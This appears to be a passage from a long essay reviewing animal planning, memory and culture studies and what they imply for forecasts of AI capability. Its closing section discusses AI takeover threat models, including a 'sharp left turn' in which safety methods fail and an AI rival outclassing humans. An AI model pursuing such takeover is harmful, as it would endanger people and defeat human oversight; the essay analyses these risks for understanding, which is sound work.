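Ravens don't normally use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so success at either is unlikely to come from instinct. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, trained five ravens to drop a stone into a box that released food, to trade a bottle cap for food, or both. Later, in another place, each raven could choose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the trader appeared 15 minutes after that.

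Four ravens took part in each task. In the stone task they chose and used the right object in 11 of 14 trials on average. In the trading task they chose the bottle cap 143 times out of 144 and traded about 78% of the caps they had chosen. When they had to wait 17 hours, they succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the cap, though each bird had only six trials per task. One raven worked out how to open the box without a stone, so the researchers dropped her from the remaining stone tests.

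Kabadayi and Osvath also tested self-control by adding a small treat to the tray. When the tray held no useful object, the ravens always took the treat. When it held a stone or cap that would earn a better reward 15 minutes later, they passed up the treat about 73% of the time. When they could use the object straight away, they passed up the treat every time. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that the ravens took the delay into account and weren't simply attached to stones and caps.

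### Jays that stored tomorrow's breakfast

People can prepare for a need they don't currently feel, as when someone shops for dinner after a heavy lunch. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis as the claim that no other animal can do this. The ape and raven experiments don't test this hypothesis, however long the animals have to wait, because the animals already want the reward, such as grapes, when they prepare to get it.

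Food-storing birds provide a better test. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues had eight western scrub-jays spend alternate mornings in two compartments, always getting breakfast in one and never in the other. Then, one evening, the researchers gave the jays whole pine nuts, which they could store, and let them into both compartments. On average, the jays stored about 16 nuts in the compartment without breakfast and about 5 in the other. They had never had a chance to store food there before, so they can't have learned where to put it from the results of earlier storing.

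The jays might have been following a simple rule, such as storing food wherever they had been hungry. Raby and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which one compartment served peanuts for breakfast and the other served dog food. In each compartment, the jays stored more of the food it lacked. Hunger alone cannot explain this, but an inherited tendency to spread each kind of food evenly would produce the same result.

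These experiments don't clearly separate present from future needs, because a bird that is storing food may also want to eat it. Jays that have just eaten their fill of one food temporarily prefer another. To separate the two needs, Correia and colleagues (2007) let scrub-jays fill up on one food before storing and a different one before retrieving. After some experience of this routine, the jays stored more of the food they had just had enough of, which was the one they would want later. According to *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025), Eurasian jays can also plan for needs that conflict with what they want now. This is the best evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but the scrub-jays could have learned from earlier rounds which food was worth finding later.

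The same review reports that an experiment similar to the breakfast one failed with Canada jays. Scrub-jays may also pay less attention to time than the breakfast result suggests. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays* (2014) looked for preferences about timing in their food storing and found none. Because jays depend on stored food, they may have evolved an ability that works only for food.

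Memory loss in humans provides some indirect evidence about foresight. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes Clive Wearing, a musician who lost most of his memory after an infection destroyed his hippocampus. He forgets events within seconds and can't imagine his own future, yet he talks fluently and can still conduct a choir. Language is therefore not enough for episodic foresight, which seems to depend on some of the same brain systems as memory of past events.

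If foresight and memory also go together in birds, jays seem to be promising candidates for planning. Scrub-jays that had stored worms and peanuts searched for the worms after 4 hours but less often after 124 hours, when the worms would have gone bad. However, a jay could know its worms are bad without mentally reliving the moment it hid them.

### How learning can look like planning

The main objection to the ape and raven studies is that an animal could pass their tests without thinking about the future. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this by simulating both studies with a model that learns values but can't imagine anything.

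The model stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of doing a particular thing in a particular situation, such as picking up a tool from a tray. The other, w, is the learned value of being in a situation. Each situation also has an inborn value, u, which is high for food and zero for a plastic pipe. Whenever an action takes the animal from one situation to the next, both stored values change:

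change in v = α × (u + w − v)

change in w<sub>old</sub> = α × (u + w − w<sub>old</sub>)

Here u and w are the values of the situation the animal has just reached, w<sub>old</sub> is the learned value of the one it has just left, and α is the learning rate. The rule for v is the same as for the lever-pressing rat, except that learned value now also counts as a reward. Animal trainers use this effect when they click just before giving food, and after enough repetitions the animal will work for the click.

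Suppose α is 0.5, food is worth 8, and everything else starts at 0. Taking the tool leads to the apparatus, and using the tool there leads to food. On the first trial, taking the tool gains no value, because the apparatus isn't worth anything yet. When the food arrives, the apparatus gains a learned value of 0.5 × (8 + 0 − 0) = 4. On the second trial, taking the tool leads to something worth 4, so its value rises to 0.5 × (0 + 4 − 0) = 2. The food then raises the apparatus to 6, and on the third trial the value of taking the tool rises to 2 + 0.5 × (0 + 6 − 2) = 4.

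| Trial | Value of taking the tool | Learned value of the apparatus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |

In Lind's choice rule, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e<sup>βv</sup>, where a larger β means that the animal more reliably picks the most valuable option. If β is 1 and the tool lies beside three distractors worth 0, the probability of taking the tool is:

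e<sup>4</sup> ÷ (e<sup>4</sup> + 3) = 54.6 ÷ 57.6 ≈ 0.95

An animal that chose at random would choose correctly only 25% of the time. Three rewarded trials are enough for the model to score nearly perfectly on the choice test, although it contains no representation of tomorrow. The long wait matters little, because learned values last. Lind points out that a raven trained to hand over tokens doesn't forget how by the next day.

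Lind's own simulations used a slower learning rate of 0.2 and 500 simulated animals, whose training roughly matched that of the real ones. The simulations reproduced the main patterns. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes because they had more training and had also learned that the distractors were useless. They passed up the small treat because the tool had become worth more to them. When Lind removed w from the model, the simulated animals no longer learned to choose the tool and took the treat instead.

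The model underestimated how well real ravens did with the stone, and it fitted the data worst in the test where apes had no use for the tool. Lind concludes only that nobody can rule out associative learning in these two studies, and says the experiments with food-storing birds are beyond the model's scope.

### Replies to the learning account

Kabadayi and Osvath had emphasised the ravens' first trials, before the birds could have learned from the test itself. The ravens chose the useful object in all eight first trials across the two tasks. But they had already had at least five rewarded trials with the stone and 35 with the bottle cap. The worked example needed only three rewarded trials, so the ravens' success on first trials isn't evidence against Lind's explanation.

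The ravens' sensitivity to delay is better evidence for planning, because an object with a fixed value should be equally attractive whether or not there is a 15-minute wait. Lind answers that the value wasn't fixed. In the test without a wait, every correct choice led immediately to food, so the objects became more valuable as the test went on. That learning can't explain the first choice in each task, which came before it. All seven first choices were correct, but ravens that chose correctly at the same rate as in the 15-minute test would get all seven right about one time in ten. The ravens had also earned more rewards during the 17-hour test, which took place between the other two.

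The chimpanzees that failed Dufour and Sterck's trading test are a problem for the learning account. They had earned many rewards with the object, so if learned value were enough, they should have collected it. Osvath and Persson argue that something more must connect a valued object to a future trade, and suggest that an ape may also need to know that people are reliable trading partners. Apes could learn that too, so the chimpanzees' failure shows that Lind's model is incomplete but doesn't show that the apes that succeeded were planning.

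The most effective reply came from an experiment that made several tools valuable. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, describe the work of a team that included both believers in animal planning and sceptics. They trained crows to push food out of a tube with a stick, to release it from a platform with a stone, and to work a food dispenser with a hook. Each trial then followed the same timetable:

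1. The crow saw one apparatus with food in it for a minute.
2. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it could choose from the three tools, a ball and a bit of apple.
3. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the apparatus.

The crows learned this timetable with the tube and stick. In the test they saw the platform on one trial and the dispenser on the next, so the right choice alternated between the stone and the hook. The stick, which had earned the most food during this training, was always wrong. Only four of the nine crows completed training. Three chose correctly in 9, 7 and 7 of their 10 trials, and the fourth in 3. Guessing would average 2 correct choices.

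An animal that responds only to the objects in front of it couldn't pass this test, because the crow chose from the same five objects on every trial. To pass, the crow had to remember an apparatus it could no longer see. This doesn't prove that the crow imagined going back. It had learned that stones go with platforms, so remembering the platform might simply have made the stone more attractive. Boeckle and colleagues can't completely exclude associative learning, but they propose a way to check. If the experimenter removed or destroyed the apparatus in front of the crow, a crow that was planning should take the apple, while one guided by association should still take the stone.

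Some crows pass a test similar to one that many young children fail, even though those children can already talk. Boeckle and colleagues cite a study in which children saw a problem and then chose between two objects. Both objects had earned rewards, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at random, although they remembered the problem.

### Three steps with the tools out of sight

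Keeping one tool for later is a short plan, but crows have also solved puzzles in which they need one tool to reach another. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues, 2009) reports tests of seven crows on tasks that required up to three tools in a row. Four crows repeatedly solved the three-tool version, but the study found no firm evidence that they planned as people do.

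Claims that animals plan call for caution because animals can combine steps they have learned separately. Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box towards a green spot and, in separate sessions, to climb on a box and peck a picture of a banana. When the picture was out of reach and there was no green spot, the pigeons pushed the box under the picture, climbed up and pecked it. Pigeons that had learned only one of the two skills never did this.

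In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) made that kind of success less likely by using screens so that a crow at one part of the puzzle couldn't see the others. In one version, the crow started with a short stick. One compartment held a stone in a tube, another a longer stick, and a third meat on a platform that only a stone could release. The crow had to use the short stick to get the stone, ignore the longer stick, and drop the stone on the platform.

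Eleven crows tried this version first. Four reached the standard of 16 correct trials out of 20 with no more than five errors, and four more reached it within 43 trials. The crows did much worse when the puzzle started with a stone. In a harder test, the right move was sometimes to take the stone straight to the meat, so the crows had to keep track of the final goal as well as the tools. Three of eight crows passed within 60 trials, and a fourth needed 69.

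Gruber and colleagues call their results conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead while using tools. The crows that succeeded with few errors support this well, since they had little time to learn the whole sequence by trial and error. The slower crows are weaker evidence. All of them had also needed a lot of training just to fetch a tool from the correct hidden compartment, making about 31 errors on average before they could do it reliably.

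A crow called Saturn shows how limited the skill can be. He solved the puzzle that began with a stick in all 20 trials, but failed the test that added the direct route to the meat. He also scored only 3 out of 10 when Boeckle and colleagues tested planning with the stone and the hook.

### Preparing for two possible futures

A good plan often has to allow for more than one outcome. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf designed a simple test of this in 2016. An experimenter drops a treat into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it may come out of either opening at the bottom. Someone who understands that both outcomes are possible should put a hand under each opening.

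Four-year-old children covered both openings from the first trial and kept doing it. Two-year-olds and apes usually covered one, as if they were guessing where the treat would fall. None of the three chimpanzees and five orangutans covered both on the first trial. Two chimpanzees and one orangutan later did so at least once. One of those chimpanzees covered both in 34 of 84 trials, but never did so consistently.

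Later results are less clear. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) mentions unpublished work in which 4 of 21 chimpanzees covered both openings on their first trial, and three individuals did so 18 times in a row. It also describes a different test by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, in which a falling rock could tip one of two trays and send its food to a human competitor. Chimpanzees steadied both trays more often when the rock fell through a forked tube than when a straight tube made its path certain. Redshaw and Suddendorf have questioned the design and interpretation of that study.

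Hope and colleagues tested 12 Asian elephants in Thailand with the forked tube. An elephant can cover both openings by holding the tip of its trunk under one and curling the rest under the other. Eight elephants did this at least once, but only a 16-year-old called Nammei did it regularly. She first did it after 205 trials. In the trials she did alone from then on, she covered both openings 46% of the time and got the food 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% she could expect from covering only one. Hope and colleagues think she probably learned to do this by trial and error.

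When the elephants worked in pairs, one of them got the food in 60% of trials. Perfect cooperation would have given 100%, but the food went to whichever elephant caught it, so they had some reason to compete.

The elephants' poor results don't show that they can't think about two possible outcomes. The trunk movement is awkward, and when food fell on the curled side of Nammei's trunk, she caught it less than half the time. An animal that eats up to 250 kilograms a day may also not care much about a few extra pieces of apple. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, give an older example of a physical limit that looked like a mental one. Gibbons seemed worse than other apes at pulling in food with a stick, but their hands are badly shaped for picking things up off the ground. When the objects were at shoulder height, the gibbons did as well as the others. Three-year-old children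 also cover both openings about as often as four-year-olds if someone first shows them both ways of responding.

### Hiding food from thieves

Planning against opponents matters more for a takeover than planning around an object such as a plastic tube. Birds that store food have opponents, because other birds watch them and steal the food.

In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton let scrub-jays store food either in private or in front of another jay. Later, when they were alone, the jays that had been watched moved much of their food to new places. Only jays that had stolen food from others did this. Emery and Clayton suggested that those birds used their own experience of stealing to predict what another jay might do. In later work with Joanna Dally, they found that jays keep track of which bird watched them at which location.

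Ravens respond to the possibility that a rival can see them, even when no rival is visible. Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues taught ravens to look through a peephole into the next room, and in 2016 they played recordings of another raven in that room. The ravens hid their food faster when the peephole was open than when it was closed, and as fast as they did when a visible rival was watching. They couldn't have been reacting to the direction of a rival's gaze, because they couldn't see a rival.

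Moving food after an observer has left looks like preparation for a future theft, but there are simpler explanations. In 2012 Elske van der Vaart and colleagues built a computer model in which stress made birds store more food. The model reproduced many of the jays' results, even though its simulated birds had no understanding of other minds. James Thom and Clayton then tested real jays and found that stress did not explain the behaviour. But in 2021 Piero Amodio, Clayton and others reported little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their food according to what a rival can see or wants to eat. Some birds are skilled at hiding food from thieves, but how much they understand about the thief is still uncertain.

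Osvath reported in 2009 that Santino, a male chimpanzee at the Swedish zoo where he and Persson worked, calmly collected stones before the zoo opened and threw them at visitors hours later. In 2012, Osvath and Elin Karvonen reported that Santino had begun hiding stones under hay near the visitors' area, so that people would come closer before he threw the stones. Nobody had trained him to do this. But the evidence comes from one animal, and he might have learned from experience that hiding stones near visitors worked well.

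### Long waits but short plans

A raven that saves a bottle cap overnight to trade 17 hours later needs only two main steps, taking the cap and handing it over. Crows solving three-tool puzzles take more steps, but with little delay between them. No animal in these experiments carried out a long series of different actions over days and repaired the plan when something went wrong.

The animals also pursued goals they already had. The apes, ravens, crows and elephants worked for food they already liked, the jays stored or protected food, and Santino was driving off strangers. Sometimes the means were new, as when ravens used stones, but none of these animals adopted a goal unrelated to its existing needs and then worked out how to achieve it.

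None of these animals planned across many domains. The ravens came closest, because they prepared for both a mechanical task and a trade. But experimenters had taught them both tasks, and in both the ravens had to choose the useful object, wait, and then use it to get food.

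## What set humans apart from other apes

People make long plans in almost any domain, which no other animal seems to do. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees and bonobos 6 to 9 million years ago, so whatever made the difference has appeared since then. If it was language, that would support the view that language is the decisive capability for AI too. Researchers have also proposed a better memory for order, a talent for learning from others, and a culture that can keep growing. These proposals overlap, because language depends on word order and children learn it from other people.

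### Language as the only difference

The psychologist Euan Macphail gave language the largest role. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), he reviewed experiments on animals from fish to monkeys and concluded that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among them. If there is none, a chimpanzee is no more intelligent than a goldfish. In a 1987 article, he suggested that humans may be more intelligent than other animals solely because they have an inborn device for acquiring language.

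Macphail had a serious argument for this seemingly absurd claim. An animal can fail a test because it isn't hungry enough, can't see the materials well or finds the movement awkward. Anyone who says goldfish are less intelligent than chimpanzees has to rule out all such causes, and he thought nobody had. Bastos and Taylor give the example of the trap-tube test, in which an animal uses a stick to get food out of a tube without letting it drop into a hole. Apes learned much faster once researchers let them pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away.

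Bastos and Taylor still think that birds prove him wrong. If unsuitable tests explained all the failures, distantly related species should differ most in their results, because it is harder to design a test that suits them equally well. But parrots and primates can both keep track of food when an experimenter hides it under one of two cups and then swaps the cups. Cats, dogs, goats and bears either fail or may succeed by a simpler learned strategy, although they are much more closely related to primates than parrots are.

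A defender of Macphail could answer that parrots and primates both have good eyesight and handle objects a lot, so tests with cups may suit them. Differences within one family of birds are harder to explain away. Pinyon jays live in flocks of up to 500, while western scrub-jays live in small family groups. Pinyon jays are better at inferring that A ranks above C when A ranks above B and B ranks above C. In the crow family, species that store food do better than species that don't on a task about places, but not on one about colours.

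Kea, a New Zealand parrot, can also combine different kinds of information, which some psychologists have thought requires language. When an experimenter takes a hidden token from each of two jars, kea choose the one more likely to be worth food, based on the proportion of such tokens in each jar and not just their number. They also take into account whether a barrier keeps the experimenter from reaching some of the tokens, and whether the experimenter has shown a preference for the ones worth food.

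Macphail's claim about animals is therefore probably false, but he could still be right that language explains the gap between people and chimpanzees, even if something else explains the gap between parrots and goats. Crows and parrots make this less likely, because evolution made them more intelligent than many of their relatives without giving them language. It could have done the same for our ancestors before anyone spoke.

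### Remembering what came first

Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, proposed that people can faithfully remember the order of arbitrary events and that other animals can't. If so, memory for order might have made language possible, since "killer whale" and "whale killer" mean different things. It might also have made planning possible, since actions often have to be done in order, such as turning a door handle before pushing.

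Their evidence came from 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In a typical test, an animal gets food for responding to a red light followed by a green one, but not to any other combination. In one such test, pigeons needed about 1,000 trials with each sequence to reach 85% accuracy. People passed 95% on the same test within 25 trials.

Ghirlanda and colleagues think that animals store no order at all, only an impression of each stimulus that fades with time. While a stimulus is present, its memory trace, m, grows towards 1. When the stimulus is gone, the trace shrinks towards 0:

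rate of change of m = r<sub>up</sub> × (1 − m) while the stimulus is present

rate of change of m = −r<sub>down</sub> × m while it is absent

Suppose each light stays on for one second, which raises its trace 80% of the remaining way to 1, and a trace halves during each second its light is off. After red and then green, the red trace has risen to 0.80 and fallen to 0.40, while the green trace has reached 0.80. The last column of the table gives the straight-line distance from each pair of traces to this pair.

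| Sequence | Red trace | Green trace | Distance from red–green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Green, green | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Green, red | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Red, red | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

An animal with this kind of memory should most often confuse red–green with green–green, because those two leave the most similar traces. The table correctly ranks how hard dogs and pigeons find the sequences to tell apart. Across 68 sets of data, the model's predictions were off by 5.9% on average.

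None of those experiments involved apes, so Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested four bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*. A screen turned one colour and then another, or the same colour twice, and the bonobo had to press one button for a particular order and a different button for any other sequence. By the end, after an average of 2,370 trials each, the bonobos averaged 46% to 52% correct on the four sequences, when guessing would give 50%. Five students who took a similar test reached 79% in about 22 trials. Only Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols, beat chance over the whole experiment, scoring 61% to 63%.

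Lind and colleagues were less successful at showing why the bonobos failed. They showed Kanzi and another bonobo, Teco, two pictures in succession and then let them choose from four. Kanzi picked one of the two he had just seen in 116 of 120 trials, and in 87 of those he picked the second. A fading memory trace would explain that preference. But if the apes relied on such a trace, they should also have been more likely to choose a picture that stayed on the screen longer, and the researchers found no such pattern.

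Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) object in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* that an ape has no way to tell from a coloured screen that order matters. They gave chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo a task in which order mattered for a physical reason. An experimenter dropped two things, one after the other, into an opaque tube above a box. If a paper towel went in first, it blocked the tube, so food dropped in afterwards stayed within reach. If the food went in first, it fell into the box, where the chimpanzee couldn't get it. The chimpanzee then chose between the tube and a less attractive reward that was always available.

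None of the chimpanzees passed within the planned 300 trials. Masindi, the youngest, passed after 324, which is quick compared with the bonobos. But no chimpanzee completed the comparison version, in which the same actions predicted the reward without physically causing it, so we can't tell whether the physical logic helped Masindi or Masindi was simply a good learner.

The results from people are more informative. Children aged 3 to 11 chose correctly in 78% of trials when order mattered for a physical reason and in 52%, close to chance, when it didn't. Adults scored 81% and 69%. Children didn't do as well without the physical reason as with it until they were 11. Yet a six-year-old knows that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things. Children who understand word order can therefore fail a test of order, so an ape's failure doesn't prove that it can't remember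 order.

Reindl and colleagues accept that a large gap between people and chimpanzees remains. Better memory for sequences may be part of the explanation, but existing tests do not separate remembering an order from realising that order is worth remembering.

### Learning from others

Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested a different idea in 2007, the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It holds that people are born with special skills for learning from one another, rather than with much better general intelligence than other apes. The researchers gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, such as finding hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that works, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about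 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%.

If apes and toddlers understand objects about equally well, much of the enormous difference between adult humans and adult apes must come from what people learn from others. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair. All the testers were human, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children had also grown up among people who talked to them, pointed things out and played games with them. In 2011, Jamie Russell and colleagues gave the tests to apes that had grown up with a lot of human communication. These apes did better than apes raised in ordinary captivity, especially on communication, and their results were much like the children's.

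Most children can already talk at two and a half, so Herrmann and colleagues' results can't show whether social learning came first and made language possible, or whether language had already improved the children's social learning.

Other animals also learn socially. For example, chimpanzees learn the meaning of a "raspberry" sound instead of inheriting it, according to the Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees learn when to use some of their calls*. Many researchers have thought that only human culture is cumulative, meaning that knowledge improves over generations because learners build on what others have found. A common test of this, discussed in Colagè and d'Errico's *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025), is whether a culture contains behaviour that no individual could have invented alone.

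Two experiments published in 2024 suggest that bees and chimpanzees can learn behaviour of that kind. Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box that a bumblebee could open only by pushing a blue tab aside and then pushing a red one. Colonies given the box for up to 24 days never worked out how to open it. The researchers taught a few bees to open it by temporarily rewarding the first step, and 5 of 15 other bees then learned both steps from them without any reward for the first.

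Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that released peanuts if a chimpanzee picked up a wooden ball, held a drawer open, put the ball in and closed the drawer. In three months, none of the 66 chimpanzees succeeded. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned the skill.

Copying a skill that one couldn't invent is necessary for cumulative culture, but it isn't enough. People designed both puzzles and trained the first animals to solve them. Neither experiment showed animals adding a step of their own and passing the longer procedure on. Some bee or chimpanzee might also have succeeded with more time. Still, if a bumblebee can learn something too hard for it to invent, that ability alone can't explain why people dominate the planet.

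Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman drew a similar conclusion in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024). They argue that other species also accumulate changes and pass them on accurately. For instance, when a young leafcutter ant queen leaves to found a new colony, she takes some of her old colony's fungus with her, and over millions of years this fungus has diverged from its wild relatives. But leafcutter ants only get better at growing fungus, whereas people can move from farming to metalworking to software. Morgan and Feldman see no obvious limit to what human culture can include.

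Morgan and Feldman suggest that people can do this because they can think of long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals. Someone who wants to give three children breakfast has to find bowls, which may mean washing some, which may mean buying soap. Each errand can contain another, and none of them has to be something people evolved to do. This is close to open-ended planning. If Morgan and Feldman are right, the difference between people and other apes may lie as much in how they plan as in how they communicate. But nobody has shown where the ability to nest goals came from, and language is an obvious candidate because its clauses fit inside other clauses.

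Archaeology offers some evidence about whether culture or language came first. Colagè and d'Errico took 103 practices that appeared over the last 3.3 million years and judged what kind of teaching each would have needed to be passed down. They conclude that people were explaining things to one another, perhaps with gestures and speech, by 600,000 years ago, and that the period between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago was crucial for the emergence of modern language. On this account, language and culture developed together over a very long time. But the dates depend on archaeologists' judgements about what would have been hard to learn, as Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge. The archaeological record also can't show directly that toolmakers talked.

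### Apes that learned symbols

If language gives people their extra abilities, teaching an ape some language should give it some of those abilities. Researchers have tested this with relational matching. An animal sees two identical objects, such as two cups, and must then choose between two identical shoes and a lock with a pen. The shoes are the correct choice because they match each other, as the cups do. Neither choice includes a cup, so the animal has to compare the relations between objects.

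David Premack reported in the 1980s that Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to communicate with plastic tokens, could solve problems like this, while chimpanzees without such training failed. In 1997, Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen found that much less training was enough. Their chimpanzees passed after learning to use one token for pairs that were the same and another for pairs that were different. They had not learned anything resembling a sentence. The tokens may have helped by making an abstract comparison concrete. If an ape thinks of the cups as "same" and the shoes as "same", it only has to match two labels.

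This supports the idea that words are tools for thinking, as Lupyan and colleagues argue about number words. But such labels aren't necessary. Joël Fagot and Thompson later got 6 of 29 baboons to match relations after thousands of trials, without teaching them any symbols. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows matched relations spontaneously after learning only to match objects that looked alike. Reindl and colleagues mention that four-year-olds similarly passed a relational test after practising an easier matching task, without any explanation in words.

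Kanzi learned much more language than those chimpanzees. He used a board of more than 300 symbols and understood a good deal of spoken English. In a 1993 study by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, he correctly carried out 72% of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Some of the requests differed only in word order. His poor score with coloured screens is harder to blame on memory, because he could use order when it determined what he had to do.

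*Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, 2026) tested whether Kanzi could keep track of something imaginary. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups, then pretended to pour one cup back into the jug. When she asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup in 34 of 50 trials, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026). Someone guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time. He was right on the first trial and was never rewarded for correct answers, so he couldn't have learned the answer from the test. In a version with an imaginary grape, he was right in 31 of 45 trials.

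Perhaps Kanzi believed the cup held real juice. To check, the researchers offered him a cup of real juice and an empty cup into which they had pretended to pour some. He chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials.

Planning seems to require something similar, because an animal that imagines tomorrow's meal has to avoid confusing it with food in front of it now. But two sceptics have suggested simpler explanations for Kanzi's choices. Juan Carlos Gómez, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), notes that Kanzi may have wanted to point to a cup with something in it and, having seen the experimenter tip one cup out, may have chosen the other just in case. Daniel Povinelli, who also doubted that apes save tools for the future, says in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* that Kanzi might have noticed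 only that the experimenter hadn't touched one of the cups. The test with real juice doesn't rule out either explanation, because an ape playing safe would also choose juice it could see.

Kanzi's mistakes are also hard to interpret. He chose wrongly in about a third of the pretend trials, but he was right about 99% of the time on the trials with real juice or grapes that the researchers mixed in, according to ScienceBlog's *The Bonobo Who Can Pretend*. He clearly understood the question and could pay attention, so he may have found pretending difficult or tried less hard when there was nothing to drink.

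Even if Kanzi was following the pretence, his symbol training may not be the reason he could. Bonobos in general may have the ability, and the training may only have let researchers test him for it. Training might instead have strengthened an existing ability or created a new one. Bastos and Krupenye think the first two explanations are more likely. Kanzi died in March 2025, and telling the three explanations apart would require testing apes without such training. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* adds that the experiment showed only that he could follow a game people had started, whereas two-year-olds routinely start their own.

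Kanzi had learned symbols, but he did not use order the way people do. Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?*, taught him to sort shapes into rounded, squared and pointed, which took 5,935 trials, and then to touch one of each in that order, which took another 4,570. Then they replaced one shape with an ambiguous one. After people touch a half-rounded, half-squared shape in the rounded shape's place in the sequence, they tend to classify it as rounded. Kanzi and two macaques didn't. If anything, Kanzi was slightly more likely to choose the other category, perhaps because he had just seen a clear example of it.

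Antoun and colleagues think people may do this by silently naming the shapes as they touch them. If so, an ape with a large vocabulary still doesn't use words to guide its thinking the way people do. Macphail could say that this supports him, because no ape has acquired a full language, so no experiment has shown what a full language would do for one. That is a fair answer, but it also means studies of language-trained apes can't show he was right.

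### What AI forecasters infer from the gap

Some AI forecasters expect a sudden jump in AI ability because they think our ancestors made one. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar design, yet only humans build telescopes. If a modest change made that much difference, a modest increase in an AI model's size or improvement in its design might turn a manageable system into one that far outclasses us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI catastrophe, has long made this argument.

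The comparison works only if the difference between individual brains explains the gap between humans and other apes, and history suggests that this difference doesn't explain most of the gap. Our ancestors had brains about as large as ours a few hundred thousand years ago, but they began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Vinding points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the leap in knowledge and technology happened between early and modern humans, not between chimpanzees and early humans. That leap came from what many people learned and passed on to one another, and a single brain accomplishes little in isolation.

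Vinding adds that some of these changes can happen only once. People went from having no symbolic language and no improving technology to having both. An AI system could improve our physics enormously, but it couldn't repeat the step from having no physics to having some. He concludes that AI won't be as incomprehensible to us as our science is to chimpanzees, and that one system is unlikely to race ahead of everyone else. The first conclusion is more convincing than the second. Even a rival we can understand can be dangerous. Spain conquered the Inca Empire within decades, with help from disease and local allies, although the Incas also had language and technology they had improved over generations.

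Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, gives a more precise explanation of the human leap. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden gain in ability across many domains that the methods for keeping an AI system safe don't survive. Pope's explanation begins with the observation that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Suppose a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years:

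2 × 20 years in seconds ≈ 1.2 billion adjustments

If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, it still keeps about 120,000 adjustments per generation, while natural selection makes one. Culture would then advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

Pope argues that human abilities jumped because culture preserved what people learned, whereas almost everything animals had learned before then was lost. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting each of them. They also train it on text, which gives it human culture from the start. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect a similar jump in AI from the same cause. He thinks AI could advance quickly in other ways, for example if AI systems do AI research or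 gather their own training data.

The argument depends on having identified the right cause, and other writers on AI safety doubt that anyone has. Animals had ways of passing on what they learned long before people did. Young animals copy their parents, for instance, and beavers inherit dams. If passing on more were so valuable on its own, the ability to do it should have evolved much earlier. Something else may have been missing, such as fire, large-scale cooperation or a few crucial ideas that made other ideas possible. If the cause was something rare that our ancestors found by chance, AI systems might find something comparable in the same way.

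Pope's own arithmetic raises the same doubt. If chimpanzees preserved only a millionth of what they learned, that would still be about 1,200 adjustments per generation, so their culture should be advancing a thousand times as fast as their genes. The Zambian experiment shows that they do pass on skills, but their culture doesn't seem to be advancing at anything like that rate. Pope can reply that weak copying doesn't lead to lasting accumulation and that speech is a far better channel. That still leaves open why one species' knowledge accumulates and another's doesn't, which research on sequence memory, social learning and open-endedness has not yet settled.

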